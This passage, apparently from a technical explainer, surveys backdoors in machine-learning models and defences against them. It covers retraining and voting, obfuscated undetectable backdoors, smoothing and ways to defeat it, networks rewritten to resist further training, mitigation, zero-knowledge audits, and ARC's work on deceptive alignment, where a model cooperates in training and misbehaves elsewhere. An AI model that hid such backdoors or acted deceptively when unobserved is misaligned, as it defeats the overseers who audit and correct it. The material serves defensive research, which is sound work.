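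With 2,000 votes, the chance that disagreements affect a quarter of the samples is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. More votes make this chance even smaller, but they don't reduce the 0.5% error rate, because all the votes are about the same input and some inputs may be hard to predict. If an average of 0.5% of the votes are wrong, then at least half are wrong in at most 1% of games, which limits the failures when the model is honest. At least a quarter are wrong in at most 2% of games, which limits the failures when it is backdoored. The defender therefore wins at least 98.5% of games, and no method can guarantee more than 99.95%.

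This takes 400 million labelled examples in total, and the requirements quickly become stricter for larger models. With a VC dimension of a billion, the same guarantee requires a disagreement rate of one in a trillion and 200 billion examples per vote. The coin flip in the game also makes triggers as common as honest inputs, while a bank would see far fewer triggers. If one application in a million is a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

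Christiano and colleagues describe the defence as a kind of regularisation. When ε is small compared with 1/d, a backdoored function has to be a strange member of its class, and retraining produces a more normal one. They also analyse a way to do this without retraining. The defender picks a random function h with probability proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m|h − f′|),

where f′ is the function in hand, |h − f′| is the rate at which h disagrees with it, P is some starting distribution, and m sets how strongly the choice favours nearby functions. The defender then checks whether h agrees with f′ on the given input. Replacing f by f* changes each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which for m = 1/ε is about 7.4. So if functions picked near f usually label the trigger as f does, functions picked near f* usually do so too. For suitable choices of P, the guarantee is weaker than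 that of retraining only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues find this method more promising in practice, because it needs a single draw, and a defender might approximate that draw by adding random noise to the model's weights.

### If a class is learnable, it is defendable

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's prediction method takes exponential time. A defender with limited computing power can replace it with an ordinary learning algorithm, if a suitable one exists. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a program with a low error rate from random examples drawn from any distribution and labelled by any function in the class.

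Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. To win with 99% confidence, for example, the defender learns each model with an error rate and a failure probability of about 0.08%, and takes 922 votes. The disagreement rate ε must be low enough to keep most training sets clean, so if the learning algorithm needs a million examples, ε can be at most one in five million.

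A class of functions can be defendable without being learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which labels every input by its own coin flips. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. That defense is trivial, but the class stays defendable if each function's description may also include one exception, an input with a special label. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, and the defender can check whether the given input is the exception. Storing the coin flips would take exponential space, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that a class of short programs with pseudorandom labels would also be defendable without being learnable.

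### A trigger that looks like any other input

Run-time detection also fails for general Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. In that case, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full code and the trigger.

The proof requires a pseudorandom function F_K, which turns a secret key K and an input x into a bit. To anyone without K, these bits look like independent coin flips. The function must also be puncturable, which means that the owner of K can make a restricted key that computes F_K on every input except x*. Someone who has the restricted key and knows x* still can't tell F_K(x*) from a coin flip.

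A standard construction arranges the function as a tree. Evaluating it on x starts with a 128-bit key, which the generator G from the secret-string program stretches to 256 bits. The first bit of x selects the left half if it is 0 and the right half if it is 1. Each later step applies G to the selected half and uses the next bit of x to choose again. After 128 steps, the output is the first bit of what is left. The restricted key consists of the 128 halves discarded on the path to x*. Any other input leaves this path at some point, and whoever has the restricted key can continue from the discarded half there. They can therefore compute the function on every input except x*. The restricted key takes up 2 kilobytes.

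The attacker lets D be uniform over all n-bit inputs and chooses f = iO(F_K) for a random K. After seeing x*, the attacker writes a program that uses the restricted key on all other inputs and has the label of x* stored separately. With the correct label F_K(x*), call the obfuscated program f̃. With the opposite label, it is the backdoored function f*, which differs from f on just one input out of 2ⁿ. The proof is a chain of pairs that the defender might receive:

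(f, x) ≡ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

Here ≡ means that the pairs have exactly the same distribution, and ≈ that they are computationally indistinguishable.

1. In the first two pairs, x and x* are both random inputs that have nothing to do with f, so it makes no difference which one the defender gets.
2. f and f̃ give the same label to every input. With enough padding to make the circuits equally large, iO hides which of the two programs the attacker obfuscated.
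3. f̃ and f* differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Then someone with the restricted key could take a bit, store it in the program, obfuscate the program and run the defender's test, which would show whether the bit was F_K(x*) or its opposite. Puncturability rules this out.

The secret-string program from earlier doesn't have this property. An examiner who receives the string s can run the program, get a 1, and notice that every other input gives 0. In the new construction, all the labels look random, so a flipped label doesn't stand out.

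The defender's only obstacle is limited computing power. With 128-bit inputs and a VC dimension of a billion, 15dε is about 4 × 10⁻²⁹, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose.

The theorem matters less for a bank, though, because few people would want a classifier whose labels look like coin flips. The retraining defence uses only the model's outputs, so obfuscating the code doesn't interfere with it. It also doesn't require f* to be learnable, because nearly all the labels from f* agree with f. If training can reproduce the honest loan classifier from examples, the bank can detect a randomly chosen trigger however thoroughly Snoogle has obfuscated the model. But the retrained models have to be very accurate. If they disagree with the honest classifier on 2% of applications, about 2% of honest applicants set off an alarm.

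The attacker in the theorem also writes the backdoored function directly, which an attacker who only poisons training data can't do. Against poisoning, the defender in Kaneko's proof needs labelled triggers. Kaneko tested one way to get them, for trigger rules that require all of k secret strings to appear in the input. Piccolo, an existing search tool, found inputs likely to set off the backdoor, and the model's replies served as labels. For k up to 2, these labels were as good as true ones. For k from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and at k = 10 most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

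### Reading the depth of a leaf

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence than retraining. It uses only information about how the model arrives at its answer, which retraining does not use.

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and goes left or right depending on the result, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. A leaf reached after testing k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs. The defender follows the given input to its leaf and flags the input if the leaf is too deep.

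This works because making an exception for very few inputs takes many tests. Suppose x* reaches its leaf after a tests in f and after b tests in f*. Every input that reaches both leaves gets different labels from f and f*. The two paths together fix at most a + b bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of the total. They can make up at most ε of the total, so a and b can't both be small.

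For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. Then a + b is at least 40. The defender raises the alarm at depth 20 or more, while a balanced tree of this size is 10 deep. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, and there are at most 1,024 such leaves, so a random input to an honest tree reaches one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger is also a random input relative to f, so with probability at least 99.9% its leaf in f is at most 19 deep. Its leaf in f* must then be at least 21 deep, which raises the alarm.

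The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has established whether small decision trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples. They can be learned efficiently by an algorithm that chooses its own inputs. A defender who has the tree can run it on any input, so they could already defend by learning, but reading the depth takes far less computation. The argument assumes that the input bits are independent, which the fields of a loan application are not.

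### A formula that fools a simple check

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the model computes its output on the given input. An obvious mechanistic defence for Boolean formulas is to check the bits that enter each gate and flag the input if any gate receives a combination that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check.

The original function is f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. The backdoored one starts with v₁ = x₁ and computes

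vₖ = (vₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ

for k = 2, 3 and so on up to n − 1, and then outputs vₙ₋₁. If xₙ is 1, each vₖ is simply xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, the same as for f. If xₙ is 0, the output is 1 only if x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1, whereas f outputs 0. The two functions therefore differ on a single input, which consists of n − 1 ones followed by a zero.

On this trigger, every OR gate receives a 1 from vₖ₋₁ and a 0 from the other side. A gate also receives this combination on ordinary inputs whenever xₙ = 1, xₖ₋₁ = 1 and xₖ = 0, which happens one time in eight. Every other combination at every gate is at least as common. If someone rewrites the formula as (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁), the first bracket reveals the trigger, because for n = 41 it is true for only one random input in 2⁴⁰. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas could begin with such a rewriting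 step. It is not known whether one exists for all formulas of polynomial size. If it does, it can't work by learning, since these formulas are not efficiently learnable under an assumption closely related to the security of RSA.

Mechanistic detectors for real networks are still unreliable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested several such detectors on language models with planted odd behaviour. Some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

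### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studied this game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and stop when there aren't. In the analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is the deceptive model, D is the distribution of training inputs, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model behaves badly. Ordinary training takes the place of the attacker.

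The retraining theorem suggests that if the two models differed often compared with one over the VC dimension, training would expose the differences and remove them. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for a defence to exist.

But the analogy fails because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave on inputs that it had identified as not part of training. Retraining works in the game because a new sample almost certainly misses the random trigger. In the real case, a model retrained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first one. Other forms of regularisation have a similar weakness, since deception might be the more "normal" solution if it follows from a general strategy that training favours.

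Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. If a model contains a mechanism that checks whether the model is being trained, that mechanism should behave differently on a trigger than on most other inputs. A detector could look for this difference regardless of how the trigger came about. So far, there are very few examples of such a defence, one of which is reading the depth of decision trees.

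The theorem about general circuits also doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because nobody expects ordinary training to produce a pseudorandom function inside an indistinguishability obfuscator. ARC argues that a trained network could still be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, with a small exception hidden in a computation that nobody can follow. Its evidence is that researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks do. This evidence is fairly weak, because a system can be hard to understand without hiding anything, and the proof requires every efficient method to fail, not just the current ones.

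### Training records in place of the key

In the circuit construction, a defender who had the original key K could win easily by computing F_K on the given input and comparing the result with the model's label. Christiano and colleagues suggest that records of training might serve the same purpose for deceptive alignment, because a developer can observe the whole training process as well as the finished model. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the paper, Hilton (2024) recommends looking at the training data and at the model during training to see when the backdoor is inserted.

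This works better against accidents than against fraud. Snoogle would have no reason to hand over K and could invent a harmless training history. A developer worried about its own model has the genuine records, but nobody has a procedure for using them that is comparable to the single calculation that settles the question with K. ARC proposed studying versions of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, or the attacker has to learn f from a dataset.

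Much of ARC's later work concerns explanations that accompany a model. In February 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Suppose such a circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A random permutation has this property with probability about e^(−2ⁿ), or around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10, so a circuit with this property probably has it for a reason. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every such circuit when given a suitable explanation of polynomial length, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false.

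Obfuscation doesn't obviously contradict the conjecture, because the conjecture only requires an explanation to exist. For an obfuscated circuit, the explanation could consist of the original circuit, the reason that circuit has the property, and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches. Finding this explanation from the obfuscated circuit alone could be infeasible, so somebody has to keep it from the start.

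ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) builds this into its "train and explain" proposal. A second algorithm runs alongside training, receives the same random numbers, and produces an explanation about as large as the network in about the same time as training. An estimator then uses the explanation to predict the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. It should do much better than sampling on rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. If the explanation includes this structure, the estimator can measure each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the three to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

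The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC accepts this because the algorithm that produces the explanation has access to the training process and isn't designed to deceive. A bank couldn't accept an unchecked explanation from Snoogle, which might have a reason to lie.

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods for some networks with random weights and partial results for two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. In 2026 an ARC researcher described the plan for powerful models in similar terms: monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and turn it into advice for an estimator.

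Some people who know the programme well doubt that it will work. Matolcsi, who had been a researcher at ARC for more than a year, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that an explanation has too little room for most details. It would still have to cover deception reliably, even though deception makes no difference to performance in training, and Matolcsi saw no way to ensure this. ARC replied in 2026 with its current, more ambitious goal, which is for the explanation to cover all the structure that training has put into the network. Nobody would then have to decide in advance what is important. The estimator would handle the unstructured details and could use more computing time on them.

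In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) distinguishes two bets behind the programme. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second, to which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Obfuscated circuits seem to be a counterexample to the second bet if only the finished circuit is available, so it matters that the explaining algorithm also has access to the training process. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months.

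## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

When an alarm at run time flags an application, the bank must still decide what to do with it. The bank could instead skip detection and treat every delivered model as suspect. It would then process the model, or its answers, in a way that removes a backdoor if there is one and does little damage if there isn't.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a simple defence of this kind, called smoothing. The bank makes many copies of an application x, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the delivered model h on the noisy copies and averages the scores. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets how far from x the copies lie.

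For models with scores between −1 and 1, they prove two bounds:

- The smoothed scores of two inputs at distance t differ by at most 3.85t/σ.
- Smoothing increases the model's average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the most that the correct score can change per unit of distance.

The limit on score differences holds for any h, even one built maliciously. The limit on the error relies on the assumptions that the correct score changes gradually and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing also takes little computation, since about 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, however many values each input has.

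The noise has to be large compared with the trigger but small compared with the distances over which the correct answer changes. Suppose an input has 10,000 values that each vary by about 1, so that two typical inputs are about 141 apart. If L is 0.01, the correct score can differ by up to 1.4 between them. Smoothing adds an error of up to 2σ, so σ can be at most 0.05 if the error is to stay within 0.1. At σ = 0.05, the theorem limits the change in score to 0.5 only for triggers shorter than 0.0065. The key to the cosine backdoor had a length of about 20 for an input of this size, about 3,000 times too long.

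The error bound is very pessimistic because it assumes the noise always shifts the correct score in the same direction. If the correct score is roughly linear around x, the shifts mostly cancel when averaged. A bank can therefore ignore the bound, choose a larger σ and measure the smoothed model's accuracy on applications with known outcomes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe because the protection against small triggers doesn't depend on the assumptions. They also cite experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues suggesting that several real networks remain accurate after smoothing.

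### When the attacker expects noise

The larger problem is that the bank has to know roughly how big the trigger is. If the signature backdoor uses a 512-bit signature and the bank flips each input bit with probability 1%, the signature survives intact in only about 0.6% of the noisy copies, so the average follows the honest classifier.

If Snoogle expects the noise, it can store each bit of the signature five times and have the check take a majority vote. The signature then survives in about 99.5% of the copies. Snoogle needs 2,560 bits instead of 512, and it has to sign a version of the application that the noise doesn't alter. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that error-correcting codes can protect a trigger against any noise much smaller than the trigger. The bank can respond with more noise, but too much makes the model useless on honest applications.

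Smoothing also fails if Snoogle wants to harm one particular person. It can build the model to reject that person's application and everything near it. The model then gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies, so averaging the answers doesn't correct it. Hardly any other applicant falls into this neighbourhood, so the model's measured accuracy doesn't drop. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give this as the reason smoothing works against ordinary adversarial examples but not against a malicious developer.

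### Further training that changes nothing

A bank might hope to damage a backdoor by training the model a little more on the bank's own data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. If small changes to a weight don't affect the error, gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

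Most natural versions of the signature check survive further training because the bank has no valid signatures. The check therefore rejects every input in the bank's data, and it would still reject them all if its weights were slightly different.

More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change it. The new network consists of three copies of the old one side by side, plus a final neuron that outputs 1 if the sum of their outputs is at least 1.5. The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3. Changing a single weight in one copy can change only one of the three outputs, so the sum stays on the same side of 1.5. Slightly changing the final neuron's cut-off has no effect either, because any cut-off between 0 and 3 gives the same result. Gradient descent changes all weights at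 once, but it calculates each change from the effect of moving that weight alone, which here is always zero.

The rewritten network is about three times as large and one layer deeper. A bank that inspected it would easily notice the three identical copies, and could delete two of them, remove the final neuron and train what remains. The final neuron is also suspicious because its hard cut-off has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent makes little progress on any network that ends in such a neuron, with or without the copies. The proof also doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks weights regardless of their effect on the output. The theorem does show that a bank can't treat further training as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

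### Making the delivered model irrelevant

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues want the repaired model to be practically the same whichever model Snoogle delivered, as long as the delivered model was accurate. This goal doesn't depend on the trigger's size or on how the backdoor works. They compare the approach to washing your hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Soap removes germs that people can't see, and washing clean hands does no harm.

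Formally, a mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the delivered model f and draw correctly labelled examples from the population D. The defender chooses a "canonical" distribution of clean models that depends only on D, for example the models that honest training would produce. The mitigator is secure if, for every f with an error of at most ε₀,

TV(mitigator's output, canonical distribution) is negligible,

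where TV is the total variation distance. The output must also be accurate. "Every f" includes obfuscated models and models with backdoors that nobody can detect.

A global mitigator returns a complete clean model. A local mitigator receives one input x* and returns only the answer for that input, which can take much less work. For numerical scores, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require only that the answer be within some δ of the canonical one. This guarantee must hold for every x*, including one that the attacker has picked, whereas the defence by retraining and voting has a guarantee only for randomly drawn triggers.

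The bank can test f's accuracy. It has to assume that the correct answers follow some known kind of pattern and that Snoogle has no control over them. The repair also has to take fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the bank could just train a new one.

### Repairing a linear score

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. If a program is right on most inputs, and the correct answer for one input follows from the answers for other, random-looking inputs, a user can work out the answer for a doubtful input without running the program on it.

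Suppose the correct credit score is 2 + 3a − b, where a and b are two features of an applicant. The bank knows that the score is linear but doesn't know the formula. An application with a = 1 and b = 1 should get a score of 4, but it contains a trigger, so Snoogle's model returns 100.

The bank picks a random application, say (3, 2), and another on the line through (1, 1) and (3, 2), say (5, 3). The model gives them the correct scores of 9 and 14. The three points are equally spaced, so the score must change by the same amount at each step. The score at (1, 1) is therefore 9 − 5 = 4, which is correct.

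This fails if the model is wrong about one of the two other applications, so the bank repeats the procedure with new random lines and takes the median. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each pair has at most a 2% chance of containing a wrong answer. With 21 pairs, the median can be wrong only if at least 11 fail, which has a probability below 10⁻¹³.

Each point the bank chooses, however, must on its own look like a random draw from the population. Otherwise Snoogle could corrupt the model in the places where the bank is likely to look. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*. If the bank chose points evenly along a radius, half of them would lie within half a radius of x*. That region contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all inputs, so Snoogle could make the model wrong everywhere in it without a measurable loss of accuracy.

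Nearly all points with the right distribution are close to the surface, and they are typically only about 1% of the radius apart. Extrapolating to the centre from two points this close together magnifies small errors about 200 times. The theorem allows for a factor of 20n with n features, which is 2,000 for the 100 features here. To get a score reliably within 0.1 of the correct one, the bank therefore needs a model that is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs.

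If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth in error to the order of n^0.9. It compares the model with some correctly labelled examples to measure any shift Snoogle built in, then subtracts that shift. Snoogle can still make the repaired answers less precise, but it can't push them up or down on average.

The basic repair only modestly reduces the bank's need for labelled examples. It uses none, whereas fitting a new linear model with 100 features takes at least about 100. But the bank needs labelled examples anyway to check that the delivered model is accurate, and a few hundred of those would be enough to fit its own model.

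### Polynomials and Boolean functions

The same idea works if the correct score is close to a polynomial of degree k. The bank queries k + 1 points on a line through x*, fits a polynomial to the answers, evaluates it at x*, and again takes the median over many lines. Relearning a polynomial in n features takes on the order of nᵏ examples, while the number of queries needed for the repair doesn't depend on n.

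But errors grow much faster. For 100 features and degree 3, the constants in the proof give a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the delivered model would have to be accurate to nearly the full precision of a 64-bit number. Better analysis could lower this figure, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of the order n^(ck), for some constant c, is unavoidable if the answer has to match the true polynomial. For even k, they compare the polynomial that is always 0 with (1 − x₁² − … − xₙ²)^(k/2). In a high-dimensional ball of radius 1, both are close to 0 almost everywhere, but at the centre the first is 0 and the second is 1. A model that always returns 0 is accurate for both, so querying it cannot reveal which value is right at the centre.

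For yes-or-no features, they construct a global mitigator. If we write each feature as +1 or −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of features. For example, the majority vote of three features is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is "τ-heavy" if all its non-zero weights are at least τ in size, so τ is ½ here. Any sufficiently accurate model has nearly the same weights as the correct function, and therefore the same list of large ones. The mitigator finds this list by querying Snoogle's model with an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. It then discards the model, keeping only the list, and estimates the weights from correctly labelled examples.

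This works only if the model's error rate is at most (τ/12)², which is about 0.17% for the majority vote. The class also includes decision trees, and for those of depth 10 the limit is about one error in 38 million. To be 95% sure that a model meets this limit, a bank would have to see it label about 110 million random applications without a mistake.

In this case, the repair saves computing time. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, whereas the standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000 features. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn from random examples even the simpler functions that depend on only log n of the features.

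Mitigation helps only if the correct labels follow a pattern. If each label were an independent coin flip, the label for one input would give no information about the label for any other, and querying the delivered model would be no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples.

### Does a correct answer reveal the attack?

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether answering a dangerous input correctly can be easier than recognising it. In their setting, an honest developer trains a model f, and an attacker then looks for inputs that f gets wrong. A defender using detection must raise an alarm whenever f is wrong. A defender using mitigation can replace f's answer, and must either answer correctly or raise an alarm. Neither may raise many alarms on ordinary inputs.

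For classification, defence by detection and defence by mitigation are provably equivalent, meaning that one exists exactly when the other does. A defender who can detect failures can return the classifier f's answer together with the alarm. A defender who can mitigate failures can compare their own answer with f's and raise an alarm if the two differ. This comparison works because each input has only one correct label.

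Two good answers to the same request for text usually differ, so comparing answers would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level k is itself an input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back into it until one is too hard for it. With a million training examples, this takes about 2,000 rounds. The defender needs only on the order of 1,000 fresh examples to answer the harder input. Half of the inputs are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a defender answer them without learning their level.

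The proof needs strong cryptographic assumptions and uses a task that would not arise in practice. It shows that one kind of defence can be possible when the other is not, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't apply directly to Snoogle, because it assumes an honest developer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the developer is dishonest, it is no longer clear that the two kinds of defence are equivalent for classification.

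The comparison still works at least for the linear credit score. A bank that calculates a score of 4 and gets 100 from the model knows that something is wrong with the model's answer. The repair therefore also allows detection at run time, which the proofs of undetectability don't rule out.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters that only screen a model's inputs and outputs can't make every language model safe. They conclude that an auditing body should have access to the weights.

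### How far this is from modern networks

The theorems about linear, polynomial and τ-heavy functions all assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which is far from true of the data people use neural networks for. A line through a photograph mostly passes through images that aren't photographs, and an image with uniformly random pixels is noise, so it has no correct label. The repair would query the model on such images, where we have no reason to expect it to be accurate even if it is accurate on real photographs.

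The repairs also require the correct answers to be close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. Nobody knows a low-degree polynomial that tells cats from dogs, and if one existed, the growth in error would probably make it useless for removing a backdoor. Credit scores are sometimes close to linear, but a bank has little need for an outside company to fit a linear model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence. They ask whether similar repairs are possible for broader families of real-world data, and whether access to the weights would help.

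Smoothing is therefore the only one of these repairs that a bank could use today on a large image classifier, but a developer who knows the noise level can defeat it.

### What a repaired model tells the auditor

If the assumptions hold, the bank can rely on the repaired answers without trusting Snoogle. Local mitigation requires the bank to keep the suspect model and query it dozens of times for each decision. Global mitigation gives the bank a new model, which may be readable. The repaired majority vote has four terms, but a decision tree of depth 10 could produce up to 262,144.

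The bank still doesn't know how the original model worked or whether Snoogle tampered with it. It could run its old applications through the repair and list those where the original decision was different. The list should include anyone who bought an approval they would not otherwise have received, but it would also include everyone for whom the original model made an ordinary error. With 100,000 old applications and an error rate of 1%, ordinary errors would put about 1,000 people on the list. Twenty of Snoogle's customers would not stand out among them, so the list would be poor evidence for a regulator who wants to prove fraud.

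The repair also does not fix faults that come from the data. If past lending decisions discriminated against one district and the bank treats them as the correct labels, the canonical model discriminates too.

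## Proving a property of a model whose weights stay secret

In the cases so far, Snoogle delivered its model in some form, even if nobody could read it. If it instead keeps the weights on its own servers and only answers queries, it can still prove statements about the weights to the bank, which would otherwise have only the answers to check. Unlike indistinguishability obfuscation, the cryptography for this already runs on real neural networks.

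Snoogle first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string made, for example, by hashing the weights together with a long random string. The commitment is binding, meaning Snoogle can't find other weights that match it, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the weights from it.

Snoogle then gives the bank a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces it that the committed weights have some property and reveals nothing else about them. The proof has to be sound, meaning that an efficient cheater has at most a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof of a false statement. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the four researchers who devised the signature backdoor, introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985 with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff.

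### Ninety correct decisions out of a hundred

Suppose the loan model is linear. It approves an application if the score w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b is positive and rejects it if the score is negative. The features are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the weights and b are secret 16-bit whole numbers. There are 100 public test cases with known correct decisions yᵢ, which are +1 or −1. Snoogle wants to prove that the model gets at least 90 of them right.

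Proof systems work with additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, so Snoogle has to turn this claim into equations. For each case it multiplies the score by yᵢ to get a margin mᵢ, which is positive if the decision is right. It also sets a secret marker cᵢ to 1 if it wants to count the case as right, and to 0 otherwise. It then proves four things:

- cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) = 0 for every case, so each marker is 0 or 1.
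- cᵢ(mᵢ − 1) is between 0 and 2²⁸ − 1 for every case.
- c₁ + … + c₁₀₀ − 90 is between 0 and 15.
- The weights and b are 16-bit numbers and match the commitment.

The range in the second line stops Snoogle from counting a wrong decision as right. If cᵢ is 1 and the margin is −2, the product is −3, which becomes p − 3 modulo a prime p and is far too large to be in the range. To prove that a number is in range, Snoogle writes it as 28 secret binary digits and shows that each is 0 or 1. The whole claim takes about 3,300 multiplications, plus those for the hash.

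The bank now knows that the committed model gets at least 90 of these cases right. It doesn't learn whether the number is 90 or 100, or which cases the model gets wrong.

The bank also can't conclude much about other applications yet, because Snoogle knew the test cases and could have fitted the model to them. With 99 features or more, a linear classifier can usually match any labels on 100 cases. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) avoids this problem by having the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor picks the test data. If the bank draws 100 random applications after the commitment, a model that is right only 80% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of passing.

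### A valid proof for a model with a backdoor

A proof establishes only the stated property. Suppose the twentieth feature is a processing code that is 0 in every ordinary application, and Snoogle gives it the weight 32,767. The model still gets its 90 cases right, and the proof is valid. But anyone who enters 255 as the code adds more than 8 million to their score, which outweighs all the other features combined if their weights are below 1,000.

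A bank that could read the weights would notice this immediately. Without them, it could ask Snoogle to prove that w₂₀ = 0, which is very easy to prove, but the bank would have to think to ask. A proof of accuracy doesn't rule out a signature check in a neural network either.

The proof also concerns only the committed model, and Snoogle could use a different one for real applications. To prevent this, the bank can demand that each decision come with a proof that the committed weights produced it. This would stop Snoogle from switching to a cheaper model. But if the committed weights contain the backdoor, Snoogle could still sell approvals, because those weights would produce the triggered decisions and the proofs would be valid.

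### ZKAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit that covers both training and later audits. The training part has four steps:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to every training example, in sorted order.
2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which training goes through the examples.
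3. For each batch, the trainer proves that gradient descent turned the old weights into the new ones.
4. The trainer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

An auditor can then send any function F of the data and weights. The trainer returns the result with a proof that it applied F to the same data and weights as before. In a copyright audit, for example, F compares every training image with a photographer's picture. The trainer can't evade the audit by leaving the picture out of the committed data, because the training proofs tie the final weights to that data.

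Most of the technical difficulty is in the arithmetic. Proof systems use whole numbers, while training makes many tiny changes to the weights, so careless rounding damages the model. To round a/c to the nearest whole number b, ZKAudit proves that 2a + c = 2c·b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c. For 7/4, this gives 18 = 8 × 2 + 2, so b is 2, whereas rounding down would give 1. Rounding to the nearest number made image classifiers up to 11 percentage points more accurate than rounding down.

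At the highest precision tested, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds for MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. The proof was 9 kilobytes long, and checking it took 10 milliseconds. At that rate, one pass through the 1,020 flower pictures used in the experiments would take one machine almost four days. Proofs for smaller versions of the network take less computation. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training.

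The audits varied a lot in price. Checking whether a film recommender ranked an item suspiciously low cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on precision, and a copyright audit of the flower classifier cost $108. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions required proofs of two training runs and cost $8,456.

ZKAudit keeps the weights secret but not the architecture. It would therefore reveal a signature check that runs as a separate program beside the network, but not one written into the weights.

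### Larger models

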